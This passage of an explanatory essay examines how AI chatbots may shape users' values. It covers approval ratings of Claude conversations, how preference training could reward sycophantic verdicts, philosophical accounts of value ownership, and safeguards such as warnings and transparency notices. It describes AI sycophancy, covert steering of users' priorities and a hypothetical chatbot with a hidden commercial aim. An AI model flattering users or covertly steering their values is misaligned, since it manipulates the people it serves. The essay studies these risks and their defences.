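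The same limits apply to the evidence of harm. The transcripts don't show that the people in the 7,883 conversations came away with values that weren't theirs. Some may have already decided to leave a partner and wanted to hear someone agree. Others may have had an abusive partner, and a blunt verdict could have helped them act on what they already valued. The transcripts rarely show what people valued beforehand and don't show what they thought a month later, so they can't establish whether these conversations distorted people's values or were harmless.

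### Approval ratings and the rise over 2025

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 564,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 80 per cent had a thumbs up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across topics.

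People may have liked these conversations for reasons other than getting a verdict, such as the warmth of the replies or having someone to talk to late at night. The researchers treat each rating as applying to the whole conversation, and they don't know how the same people would have rated a reply that turned the question back to them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

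Approval was below average in conversations that the model classified as actual distortion of value judgments or actions. This implies that the model flagged some distorted value judgments among the rated conversations, although it flagged none in the main sample. But the researchers had found no genuine example to test this classification on, so the flags don't confirm that any value judgments were distorted. The low ratings are unsurprising, because a conversation qualified only if the user expressed regret or something close to it.

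Over the same period, moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues considered several causes and could not settle on one. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but took place over several months. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. People may also have sent fewer complaints as the models made fewer basic mistakes, which would raise the share of personal conversations among the rated ones even if it did not rise in ordinary use.

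### How training on approval could favour verdicts

High approval matters because developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their replies, usually through a preference model that predicts which replies people will like. Suppose many people ask whether they are being selfish. If 85% of those told "No, you deserve this" approve of the reply, but only 75% of those asked what they owe their partner do, the preference model would learn to score the reassurance higher. The chatbot would then learn to give it more often, without any developer having intended this. Ratings also record how people feel when they read the reply, so a question that annoyed the woman in the evening would still score lower than reassurance, even if it helped her a month later.

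Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also favours replies that take over the user's judgment. They used Claude to invent 360 conversations likely to draw out potentially distorting replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. The preference model then picked the best reply from larger and larger sets. If it favoured replies that took over the user's judgment, they should have won more often as the sets grew. Their share hardly changed, so the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged them much.

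This is some evidence against a strong bias in Anthropic's training, at least for that model. But the test used invented conversations and covered beliefs and actions as well as value judgments. The grading was also unreliable. Two replies with identical advice sometimes received different classifications because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A company that relied more directly on its users' ratings might get a different result, since users rated the flagged conversations more favourably.

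Developers can also train models on something other than approval. To train Claude Opus 4.7, one of its newest models in April 2026, Anthropic used invented conversations about relationships and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles. The company then tested the model on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, though other changes between the two models may explain part of the drop.

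A less sycophantic chatbot can still take over people's value judgments. A chatbot scores better on Anthropic's measure if it speaks frankly and holds its position under pressure. One that told the woman she was being selfish, and stuck to it when she objected, could score well while making the judgment for her.

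## When a revised value is still one's own

Sharma and colleagues counted a value judgment as distorted only if the user later disowned it. Under this rule, a permanent change in values that the person is glad of is not a distortion. Researchers cannot tell from transcripts whether the rule is right, because that depends on what makes a value a person's own. Philosophers argued about this long before chatbots existed, usually using hypnotists and brainwashers as examples.

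### The displacement argument

The fear that AI replaces people's values rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A value is one's own only if it came about in a way one could inspect and accept.
2. The framing of an AI's replies can change a person's values without the person noticing.
3. That framing comes from the model and not from the person.
4. So a value that someone revises in conversation with an AI may not be their own.

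The second premise seems to be true of value priorities, at least for a few minutes. These priorities shifted after neutral conversations in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, and people often don't notice an AI's influence on them. The premise is still a conjecture for lasting values. Framing also doesn't always work. Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that researchers have to work hard to find reliable framing effects, that some of these effects shrink with experience, and that one group of researchers found no evidence that "nudges" work after correcting for unpublished failures.

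The third premise is roughly right. The woman with the job offer decides what to tell the chatbot, so part of the framing is hers. But in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, each chatbot gave nearly the same replies to everyone who discussed the same dilemma with it, which suggests that the model supplies most of the framing.

Even if all three premises are true, there is a gap between them, because premise 2 concerns influence that people don't notice, while premise 1 concerns influence that they couldn't inspect or wouldn't accept. The woman might miss the slant of a conversation at the time but find it the next day by rereading the transcript and counting how many of the questions were about her work, which she couldn't do with a talk over dinner. It is harder to find what the chatbot left out, because the transcript doesn't list the questions it could have asked.

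Much therefore depends on how strictly we read premise 1. In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn a strict reading into a design rule for AI journaling apps. Their rule, "Internal Origination", is that insights "must arise from within, not be imposed externally". They draw on Aristotle, for whom an action is voluntary if it starts in the agent and the agent knows the circumstances, and they cite a study in which people found unprompted AI questions intrusive while writing a diary. Taken literally, the rule would disqualify even an insight that came from a friend's question, but Kim and colleagues allow an app to help people in difficult moments as long as the users keep their own judgment, much as Aristotle's sailor still acts voluntarily when he throws his cargo overboard in a storm.

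### What a person stands behind now

Premise 1 concerns the past, but for the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, what matters is how a person relates to their desires in the present. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) observes that people have desires about their own desires. He imagines a drug addict who hates his craving and wants his wish to abstain to win. By siding with that wish, the man makes it "more truly his own", and he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will. Another addict has the same craving but is delighted with it and would try to restore it if it faded. His will isn't free, because he couldn't stop if he wanted to, but he has made the craving his own by endorsing it.

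Frankfurt wrote about desires, but the idea extends easily to values. If the woman wants her ambition to determine where she lives, and has no reservations about this, the ambition is hers wherever it came from. Frankfurt accepts this consequence, saying in a footnote that if somebody had deliberately turned the second man into an addict, that person and the addict might both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. In a later reply to a critic, which Cyr (2018) quotes in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, he adds that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character and the person would still be responsible for acting on it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us.

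Many philosophers find this hard to believe because of cases like one that Cyr adapts from Alfred Mele. Beth has worked for years to become a kind person. One night, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys cruelty. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she thinks it over, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and acts on it. Beth fully endorses her desire, yet most people would say that it isn't really hers.

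The theory also faces a regress. If a desire becomes the woman's own because she wants to have it, we can ask what makes that second desire her own, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves nothing further to ask. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, questions whether this reply succeeds, even with Frankfurt's later notions of wholeheartedness and satisfaction. The reply is especially weak for conversations with an AI, because a skilful persuader aims to produce this kind of commitment.

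### How the value came about

John Christman, another American philosopher, kept the idea of self-reflection but applied it to a person's past. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, accepts that nobody is self-made and that other people influence all our values. He asks whether the person would have gone along with the influence. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. In plainer words, a desire is a person's own if:

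- the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance;
- the reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman uses "desire" broadly enough to include values, so his conditions apply directly to the woman's case. They support premise 1, but in a form that makes the displacement argument much less sweeping. The test is how she would have reacted if someone had interrupted the conversation and told her that eight of the chatbot's ten questions had been about work, so she need not have noticed the influence herself. Her new priority passes if she would have said it was about time somebody asked her about work, and fails if she would have insisted on talking about her partner as well.

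People can also choose to be influenced. In another note, Christman argues that for any method of influence, however strange, somebody could freely want their choices to come about that way. If the woman thinks she is too timid and asks a chatbot to push her towards bolder choices, the resulting boldness can be her own, even though the pushing was one-sided.

This approach depends on what she would have done, which nobody can observe. Asking her afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because her priorities have already changed. Experimenters could get better evidence by showing some users the slant of the questions during the conversation and others only at the end, then comparing how many in each group objected.

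### What a person senses

Carl Rogers, who founded person-centred therapy, thought that people discover their values by paying attention to their experience. In *Toward a Modern Approach to Values* (Rogers, 1964), he starts with infants, who follow their own reactions, wanting food when they are hungry and pushing it away when they are full. As children grow, he argues, they learn that love depends on wanting the right things, so they take over their parents' values and lose touch with their own reactions. In one example, a boy senses that his parents prize him more when he talks of becoming a doctor than an artist. He comes to want medicine above all else, but keeps failing chemistry at college despite having the ability to pass.

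Therapists call such adopted values introjected. Counselling Tutor's *Introjected Values* reproduces a principle of Rogers's that people experience these values as if they were their own, which makes them hard to recognise from the inside. Asking the boy whether he stands behind his ambition would therefore be no use. Gendlin (1967) writes in *Values and the Process of Experiencing* that people usually report the values they have arrived at but say little about how they got there, and he proposes judging values by that process.

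On this view, the origin of a value matters, as premise 1 says, but the woman would learn less from inspecting the chatbot's questions than from noticing how she feels when she pictures herself in the new job. If the picture excites her even when nobody is there to impress, the value is probably hers.

Rogers's account has its own bias, however. *To Be That Self Which One Truly Is* (Rogers, 1961) describes clients in therapy as moving away from "oughts" and pleasing others, and towards directing their own lives. Anyone who treats this as a sign of growth will tend to see a shift towards personal focus as self-discovery, and may overlook that a chatbot could have caused it. The excitement test is also unreliable straight after a conversation that dwelt on how exciting the job would be.

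### Making principles and judgments fit

A philosopher who distrusts both gut feelings and life histories might look at how well a person's views fit together. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trace the best-known version of this idea to John Rawls, who described reflective equilibrium in 1971. In this process, people compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, until the two agree.

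The woman might hold the principle that people should keep their promises to a partner, but also judge that her cousin did nothing wrong by moving abroad after promising to stay. She could condemn her cousin, or decide that such promises lapse when circumstances change a lot. Either revision might conflict with another of her judgments, so she has to keep checking her principles and judgments against each other.

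Rawls meant this as a way to justify moral views, and it does little to show whose views they are. Where a value came from doesn't matter as long as it fits the rest. Christman objects to theories of autonomy that rely on this kind of fit. He argues that thorough conditioning could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life, that was entirely the work of others.

A chatbot could affect the outcome without any conditioning, because it helps choose the cases the woman considers. If every example it mentions is of somebody who stayed for a partner and regretted it, she will adjust her principles to fit. She may reason flawlessly and still end up with different principles than she would have with other examples.

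### Surviving further questions

Writing with AI in mind, the University of Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes that outside influence can leave people in charge of their own judgments. His model is a philosophy class. Students often start out believing that knowledge is justified true belief. The teacher then asks about someone who looks at a watch at noon and correctly believes that it is noon, without realising that the watch has stopped. Most students conclude that this person doesn't know the time, so they give up their definition. According to Koralus, this change of mind is their own whether they thought of the question themselves or got it from a teacher, because they used their own judgment to answer it.

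Koralus calls the goal erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. A judgment is in this state if the person would keep it no matter which of an appropriate range of questions came up. They needn't have considered any of these questions. If Koralus has stocked his fridge with care, he can eat whatever he finds there and expect that further thought about health or shopping would not change his choice. He couldn't expect this if the fridge were full of cake and champagne.

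The range of questions has limits, so someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether a better dinner is taking place elsewhere. For the woman, an appropriate range would surely include how her partner would cope, whether she would still want the job without the title, and what she would think of a friend who made the same choice. Koralus admits that nobody can set the limits once and for all. He expects communities of people who care about the truth to work out over time which questions matter, which makes his test less exact than it first appears.

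Questions can also mislead. In another of Koralus's examples, he is in a hurry and would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular today, and he orders that for fear of missing out, which is not a reason he would accept on reflection. The app gave him no false information and left all his options open. Because "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", Koralus adds that the questioner must be trying to help the person reach a judgment that lasts.

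Koralus is concerned with judgments about what is true or what to do at a particular time. A value covers many situations, so it would have to withstand many more questions. His account also conflicts with a literal reading of the rule of Internal Origination, since he accepts questions from any source. Like Christman, he considers more than the person's present endorsement, but he mainly tests a judgment against questions the person may yet face, whereas Christman examines how the value developed.

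### Four ways to the same priority

Suppose the woman comes to put her career above staying with her partner in their city. A year later, she still does, and she has no reservations about it. She could have got there in four ways:

- Over several dinners, a friend who once moved for work argues that she would regret staying. She knows the friend's history and argues back.
- She reads a novel about a musician who gives up touring for her husband and slowly stops playing. The novelist chose every scene, and the woman knows it.
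- A chatbot recommends nothing and asks ten questions, eight of them about her work. Nobody planned this slant.
- A recruitment firm's chatbot asks the same ten questions in the same words. The firm earns a fee if she moves, and she doesn't know this.

| Account | Friend | Novel | Questioning AI | AI with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Christman | Hers | Hers | Hers, unless she would have resisted the slant | Probably not hers, since she would have resisted on learning of the fee |
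| Rogers | Hers if it matches her own experience, doubtful if she wanted the friend's approval | Hers if it matches her own experience | Hers if it matches her own experience, doubtful if the chatbot kept praising her | The same as for the questioning AI |
| Reflective equilibrium | Justified if it fits her other views | The same | The same | The same |
| Koralus | Hers if it would survive further questions | The same | Probably hers if it would survive, though the slant is a reason for doubt | Not hers, because the firm was not trying to help her think |

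On Rogers's account, a value taken from a friend is, surprisingly, less likely to be one's own than a value taken from a novel. People take over values from those whose love they fear losing, and readers don't fear losing a novelist's love. A chatbot falls somewhere in between, since it can praise a user but can't cut her off socially as a friend could.

The last two columns are the most instructive because their conversations are identical, so any difference between them must come from something outside the transcript. They don't differ on Frankfurt's account or under reflective equilibrium. They do on Christman's, because the fee is part of the history of her new priority and she would have wanted to know about it.

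Koralus's account has more trouble with this case. He judges a question by whether it in fact helps the person towards a stable judgment, and by that test the same ten questions must help equally in both conversations. But he also says that the questioner must aim to help, which the firm does not. One way to reconcile these claims is to ask what each chatbot would have done if the woman had answered differently. If she had begun to talk about how much she would miss her partner, an honest questioner would have followed her, while the firm's chatbot would have brought her back to the salary, because it asked good questions only when her answers happened to suit the firm.

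The questioning AI has no secret client, but if its training makes it return to the topic of work no matter what she says, it behaves like the firm's chatbot even though nobody intended it to. So a person has reason to doubt that a value is their own if the chatbot had a hidden aim or if it didn't respond to what they said.

Christman's version of premise 1 seems the most defensible. It explains what is wrong with Beth's new character and with the hidden fee, without ruling out the influence of friends and novels. With that version, the displacement argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a value revised in conversation with an AI is not a person's own if the person would have resisted the influence had they seen how it worked. Nobody has yet tested how often that happens.

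### Values always come from somewhere

Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that everyone learns their first values from other people. If people ever act freely, their first free actions must come from a character they didn't choose, so a lack of control over one's character can't rule out freedom. He concludes that even Beth may act freely, though less freely than someone who shaped her own character.

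One reply is that a child has no earlier values for an adult to erase. Beth lost a character she had spent years building, and a woman whose values an AI displaced would lose something similar. Many philosophers think the problem lies in how the change happens. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a "bypassing" view, on which manipulated people acquire attitudes in a way that bypasses their capacities for control over their mental life, such as the capacity to assess and endorse their own values. Upbringing can develop these capacities, but the psychologists who changed Beth overnight bypassed hers.

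Framing is an awkward case for this view. The woman thinks hard about her salary and her prospects, so the framing doesn't entirely bypass her reasoning. But she doesn't control which considerations come up first or are discussed at greatest length. It is probably best to treat this as partial bypassing, which fits Cyr's idea that control comes in degrees.

Other philosophers think that a person's autonomy depends on their relationships. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) distinguishes the claim that relationships help cause autonomy from the claim that autonomy partly consists in having a certain social position. If either claim is right, talking to others about one's values is a normal part of having values of one's own, and the displacement argument can't rest on outside influence being a defect in itself.

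### Whether there was anything to displace

The woman may have had no preference about this move until she talked it over. If so, the AI did not replace an existing preference. Koralus, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang, notes that people partly discover their values and reasons by making decisions.

This is a good objection to saying that preferences are displaced, but it is less convincing for values. She may have cared about achievement and about her partner for twenty years. However, she may not have decided how much of one she would give up for the other, and this is what the conversation changed. "Displacement" is the wrong word for that change, but the influence may matter more as a result, because without an old conviction she would be less able to resist the first framing she encountered.

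### When the endorsement is part of the influence

The conversation may have produced both the woman's priority and her approval of it a year later, so her approval may be weaker evidence that the priority is hers than it seems. Christman raises this problem for Robert Young's theory that a desire is a person's own if they still identify with it after learning where it came from. Fierce enough conditioning, he argues, could make people identify with a desire even then.

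His second condition, that nothing inhibits self-reflection, should exclude such cases. But it does so only if we can recognise when self-reflection is inhibited, and that takes further reflection, which might also be distorted. If we require reflection free of all influence, nobody will qualify.

The problem is much less severe after a single conversation than in Beth's case. The psychologists replaced all of her values at once, so she had none left on which to base an objection. A ten-minute chat may make achievement matter more to the woman, but it leaves her honesty, her memories and her affection for her partner in place, and she can use these to judge the change. Taking every decision to the same chatbot for years would be more worrying, because the values she used to judge each change might themselves have come from earlier conversations.

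### Someone talked out of a cruel view

A father believes, as his own father did, that a boy who cries deserves to be mocked until he stops. He tells a chatbot that his seven-year-old is "too soft". The chatbot asks the father what happened when he cried as a child, what he learned from it, and whom his son will go to when frightened. The father stops mocking the boy, and a year later he is ashamed that he ever did it.

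The chatbot's questions were surely slanted, so the displacement argument seems to cast doubt on his new value. But anyone who applies premise 1 to the new value must also apply it to the old one. He came to believe in mockery by being mocked, not by examining the reasons for it, and as a boy he would have resisted this if he could. On Christman's account, the cruel view was probably never his own. Rogers would call it introjected, and Koralus would point out that he gave it up at the first serious question. Only Frankfurt must say that it was fully his for as long as he endorsed it.

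If this man had refused all influence, he would therefore have protected his father's values rather than his own. The people who most need outside questions are often those who inherited a prejudice and have never heard anyone dispute it.

Whether the change was good is also a separate question from whether it was his own, though the case makes the two easy to confuse. A chatbot could use the same technique to lead a gentle father to mock his son, by asking how the boy would manage among tougher children. And if the chatbot had changed the cruel father's mind by inventing a study, he would have reason to resent the method even though his son was better off. Some people would accept such deception to spare a child, and they may be right, but they should then say that the boy's welfare outweighed his father's control over his own values, rather than deny that the chatbot influenced him improperly.

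### One adviser for millions

Suppose a million people face a decision like the woman's, and half would move without advice. If they all consult the same chatbot and it raises each person's chance of moving by two percentage points, about 20,000 more will move. If each asks a different friend instead, and each friend randomly raises or lowers that chance by two points, the typical net effect is only about 20 people (0.02 × √1,000,000).

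Each of the million people could still pass every test of whether their values are their own. They might stand behind their choice, accept how they reached it, and stick to it under further questioning. The difference appears only in the total, so if something is wrong here, it is not that anyone holds values that aren't their own.

Friends do not influence people in random directions. People in one town may share a church, a newspaper and much of their upbringing, and a bestselling novel can influence a million readers in the same direction. Agreement also does not prove that anything has gone wrong. If a shared adviser persuaded a million fathers to stop mocking their sons, few people would object that the fathers had become more alike. Rogers expected people who were open to their experience to arrive at similar values, and Qiu and colleagues mention a debate about when people who reach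 reflective equilibrium separately will agree.

Koralus nevertheless gives three reasons to think that a shared AI adviser is different. The first is that it can influence many people from one source while tailoring that influence to each of them. Everybody in a town can read the same newspaper and argue about its bias, but if a chatbot words its advice differently for each user, people have no common text to criticise. A general notice that the AI may influence them would be of little use.

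His second reason is that people may want to exploit the adviser. When many users rely on one model, or on several that are similar because they learned from the same data, anyone who learns how to influence the answers can reach all of those users. An employer who wanted more applicants to relocate, for example, would find it much easier to influence one chatbot than a million of the applicants' friends. Agencies already sell companies help with appearing in ChatGPT's responses.

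The third is about learning from mistakes. Koralus compares personal decisions to science and markets, where many people try different things and adapt to the results, and no central body has to know the right answer in advance. He worries that an AI with a fixed picture of the world will screen out options before anyone tries them. It may also influence the standards people use to judge its advice and to decide whether to keep using it.

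This last danger exists even if the adviser is unbiased and well-intentioned. Suppose the chatbot is right today that most people in the woman's position would be happier if they moved. In ten years, remote work or a housing crisis might make staying the better choice. People would normally learn this from couples who had stayed, but after a decade of consistent advice to move, there would be fewer of those couples to ask.

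## What protects a user's own values

Christman considers a value a person's own if they would have accepted the influence that shaped it had they noticed that influence. A safeguard could therefore help people notice the influence while they can still object, or weaken it. Researchers and developers have proposed ways to do both, but their trials have mostly measured opinions and reasoning, so any conclusion about values is partly guesswork.

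### Warning people about bias

Much of the evidence on warnings comes from research on autocomplete, where an AI suggests how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad, but did not tell the participants.

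People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the side it favoured. Their opinions also shifted: in a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

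If people are influenced because they don't notice the slant, telling them about it should help. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested this in a study published in March 2026, with two experiments and 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

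In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some had an AI assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. People with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group, on a five-point scale. The assistant also shifted views more than the list did, so the arguments alone can't explain the effect. Even the 30 per cent or so who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's view, though they had seen the suggestions while writing.

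The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting by convicted felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Its 1,097 participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, so the researchers could measure how far each person moved. They warned some people about the bias before the writing task and told others immediately after it. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. With 1,097 people spread over several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it is unlikely to have missed a large one. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

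Williams-Ceci suggests that people may work out what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it. Either way, a warning would do little unless it changed what they wrote.

Warnings about flattery have had similar results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o that sided with them. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less (d = −0.18 for trust in its morals), but were about as convinced they had been right (d = −0.08) and no more willing to make amends (d = 0.06). Adding that such flattery harms relationships did not help either.

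People who saw the banner also felt just as understood and cared for, and those feelings may be how flattery influences them. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels give a false sense of protection. The woman with the job offer might read the banner, think she is allowing for the flattery, and still end up more certain that her partner is being unreasonable.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

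A notice protected users' views better when it showed them the chatbot's instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no meaningful difference (13.1 points). Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

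The plain label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this, but this evidence suggests that will do little to protect their opinions. People who saw the fuller notice learned something new, and they reported arguing back more in their minds.

It is not clear why this notice worked when the others failed. Perhaps it gave users a definite position to argue against. Flattering replies offer no such position because they agree with the user, and the argument in an autocomplete suggestion appears as the rest of the user's own sentence. The studies also differed in their topics and outcomes, so this is only one possible explanation.

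The method is hard to apply to a chatbot that has no hidden aim. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, value priorities shifted even though the instructions barred the models from recommending anything, so showing people those instructions would have falsely reassured them. A useful notice would have to describe the effect instead, for example: "People who discussed similar dilemmas with this chatbot gave more weight to their own interests afterwards." Researchers would first have to measure that effect for each model and kind of question, and no trial has tested whether such a notice would help.

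A notice that makes people resist an argument has a drawback when the argument is good. Such a notice might have kept the father who mocked his son from listening to the chatbot that changed his mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see the same problem for governments that want to use chatbots to inform the public, since people who saw the fuller notice also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. They add that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

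Telling people afterwards seems to help less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored books. When the researchers later told them, the share who valued their choice fell by only about five percentage points, and the vast majority kept the book. They may simply have liked it, but people may also look for reasons to stand by a choice they have already made. The woman would have stronger motives to do so after signing a contract.

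### Letting the user choose the direction

Another approach is to show people when the AI is steering the conversation and let them take over. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) tried this in *Why This and Not That?* with Reflecti-Mate, which normally steers the user towards whichever kind of thought they have neglected without telling them. The new version paused whenever it was about to do this and opened a side panel.

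The panel showed the pattern the program had found, such as many thoughts about feelings and few about practical constraints. It included questions about whether the user recognised the pattern, why they thought it was there, and what they wanted to explore next. The options appeared in random order, with no indication of which one the program would have selected.

The researchers tested this on 62 people who were facing a big life decision. The panel opened 232 times, or nearly four times per person. People recognised the pattern 89 per cent of the time, but chose the direction the program would have taken only 45 per cent of the time. If the program had acted silently, it would have taken them in a direction they didn't want in more than half of these cases.

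Their explanations show that the same pattern could have very different causes. In 28 per cent of cases, people said they had deliberately concentrated on one thing because it mattered most. In 20 per cent, they recognised a habit, such as rationalising bad feelings instead of facing them. Others named an emotion, such as guilt, or had no idea. If the woman talks only about her career, a program that counts her thoughts can't tell whether she is avoiding the subject of her partner or the two of them have talked about little else for a month.

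Tarvirdians and colleagues also report that when people continued the conversation, they moved away from the dominant kind of thought 74 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that seeing the pattern encouraged people to broaden their thinking, but the evidence is weak, because someone picking at random among three kinds of thought would move away from the dominant one two-thirds of the time. The study shows that people use the choice when they get it. It does not show that the choice protects their values, because it did not measure values and had no comparison group that was steered silently.

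The panel also steers users, because telling someone that they have said little about practical constraints suggests that they should say more. The panel reveals only the steering that the designers programmed. Reflecti-Mate's rule is easy to display because it is explicit. An ordinary chatbot that spends four sentences on salary and one on the partner follows no such rule, so its developers would need another program to detect the imbalance.

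### Five principles for journaling apps

Kim and colleagues' reflective agency framework is meant to build protection for users' own values into the design of apps that help people reflect. The first of its five principles, Internal Origination, is that insights should come from the user. The researchers compared the principles with six journaling and chat apps: Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper.

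| Principle | What the app should do | Where an app falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Origination | Let the user start the reflection and decide what an experience means | Mindsera produces automatic summaries such as "25% stress and 75% frustration" |
| Calibrated Responsiveness | Give more help when the user needs it and step back when they don't | Wysa's fixed pattern of messages can miss changes in mood |
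| Reflective Ambiguity | Leave room for more than one interpretation | Youper turns emotional trends into scores on a dashboard |
| Transparency of Mediation | Show how it arrived at its suggestions | Rosebud doesn't explain where its feedback comes from |
| Self-Continuity and Ethical Flourishing | Help the user connect past and present and grow in line with their values | Replika remembers past conversations but seldom refers to them |

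Day One leaves the most to the user. It offers templates and little AI, which protects users' independence but can make it hard to get started.

The researchers also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to start their reflections always or mostly by themselves, and 13 said that an entry rephrased by AI would not feel like their own thoughts. Yet nearly all were willing to consider the AI's view of their experiences. Eleven wanted objective advice and strategies when they discussed a challenge in their lives, and ten wanted questions that would make them think more deeply. Half found AI summaries very helpful, although Reflective Ambiguity warns against them.

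Twenty people are too few to show what users want in general, and a survey of preferences can't show which designs protect anyone's values. No trial has compared an app that follows the principles with one that doesn't. The principles can also conflict. To adjust its help to someone's mood, an app has to infer that mood, often from a lot of personal data, and so it interprets the user's experience before the user does.

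### Writing first and deciding later

People can also protect themselves without any change to the software. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, because "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". His team's experiments did not test this habit. Participants in the second experiment had rated their opinions on a scale weeks earlier and still shifted, which suggests that recording a rating isn't enough. Writing out reasons might be enough, since Bernard, Maio and Olson found that people were harder to persuade after working out their own arguments.

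The best recent evidence on the timing of AI use comes from a test of reasoning. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and the stage at which they could use a chatbot varied. The table shows average essay scores, which depended mainly on the number of valid arguments.

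| When people could use the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Starting with the chatbot helped people who had only 10 minutes. People with 30 minutes tended to do better if they began on their own, although none of the differences between the 30-minute groups was significant by itself. The result for one-sidedness was clearer. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays favoured their own side less (3.42 against 4.41). This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people who reflected alone in writing became slightly more extreme. Thinking alone first and then hearing the other side may combine the advantages of both.

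Writing first also seems to make people feel that a decision is theirs. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 21 people two AI assistants for an investment task. One recommended funds, while the other asked people to explain their own plan and then added comments to their text. People found that the second fitted their thinking better, and *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that they seemed to feel more ownership of their decisions. With the first assistant, they tended to blame the AI for poor results. However, writing a plan took more effort, the recommendations gave people more new ideas, and participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. If advice comes after people have settled on a plan, they can also find it hard to take in anything that doesn't fit.

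None of these experiments measured values, and no trial has tested whether writing first protects them. Writing first would also not give the woman an unaltered record of what she valued before the conversation, since Maio and Olson found that writing down reasons can change how important a value seems. But any change would come from her own reasons, and she could reread them after talking to the chatbot.

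Waiting until the next day to decide is simpler still. A night's sleep might be enough to undo a shift like the one in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where the groups no longer differed detectably by the next task. Waiting would probably do less against a chatbot that argues for a view, because some of those effects lasted for weeks. It also works poorly if she spends the evening rereading the conversation, and it can be a problem if the employer wants an answer by Friday. No trial has tested this safeguard either. Researchers could ask half of a group to decide straight after talking to a chatbot and the other half the next day, then compare their choices.

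### What developers ask of their models

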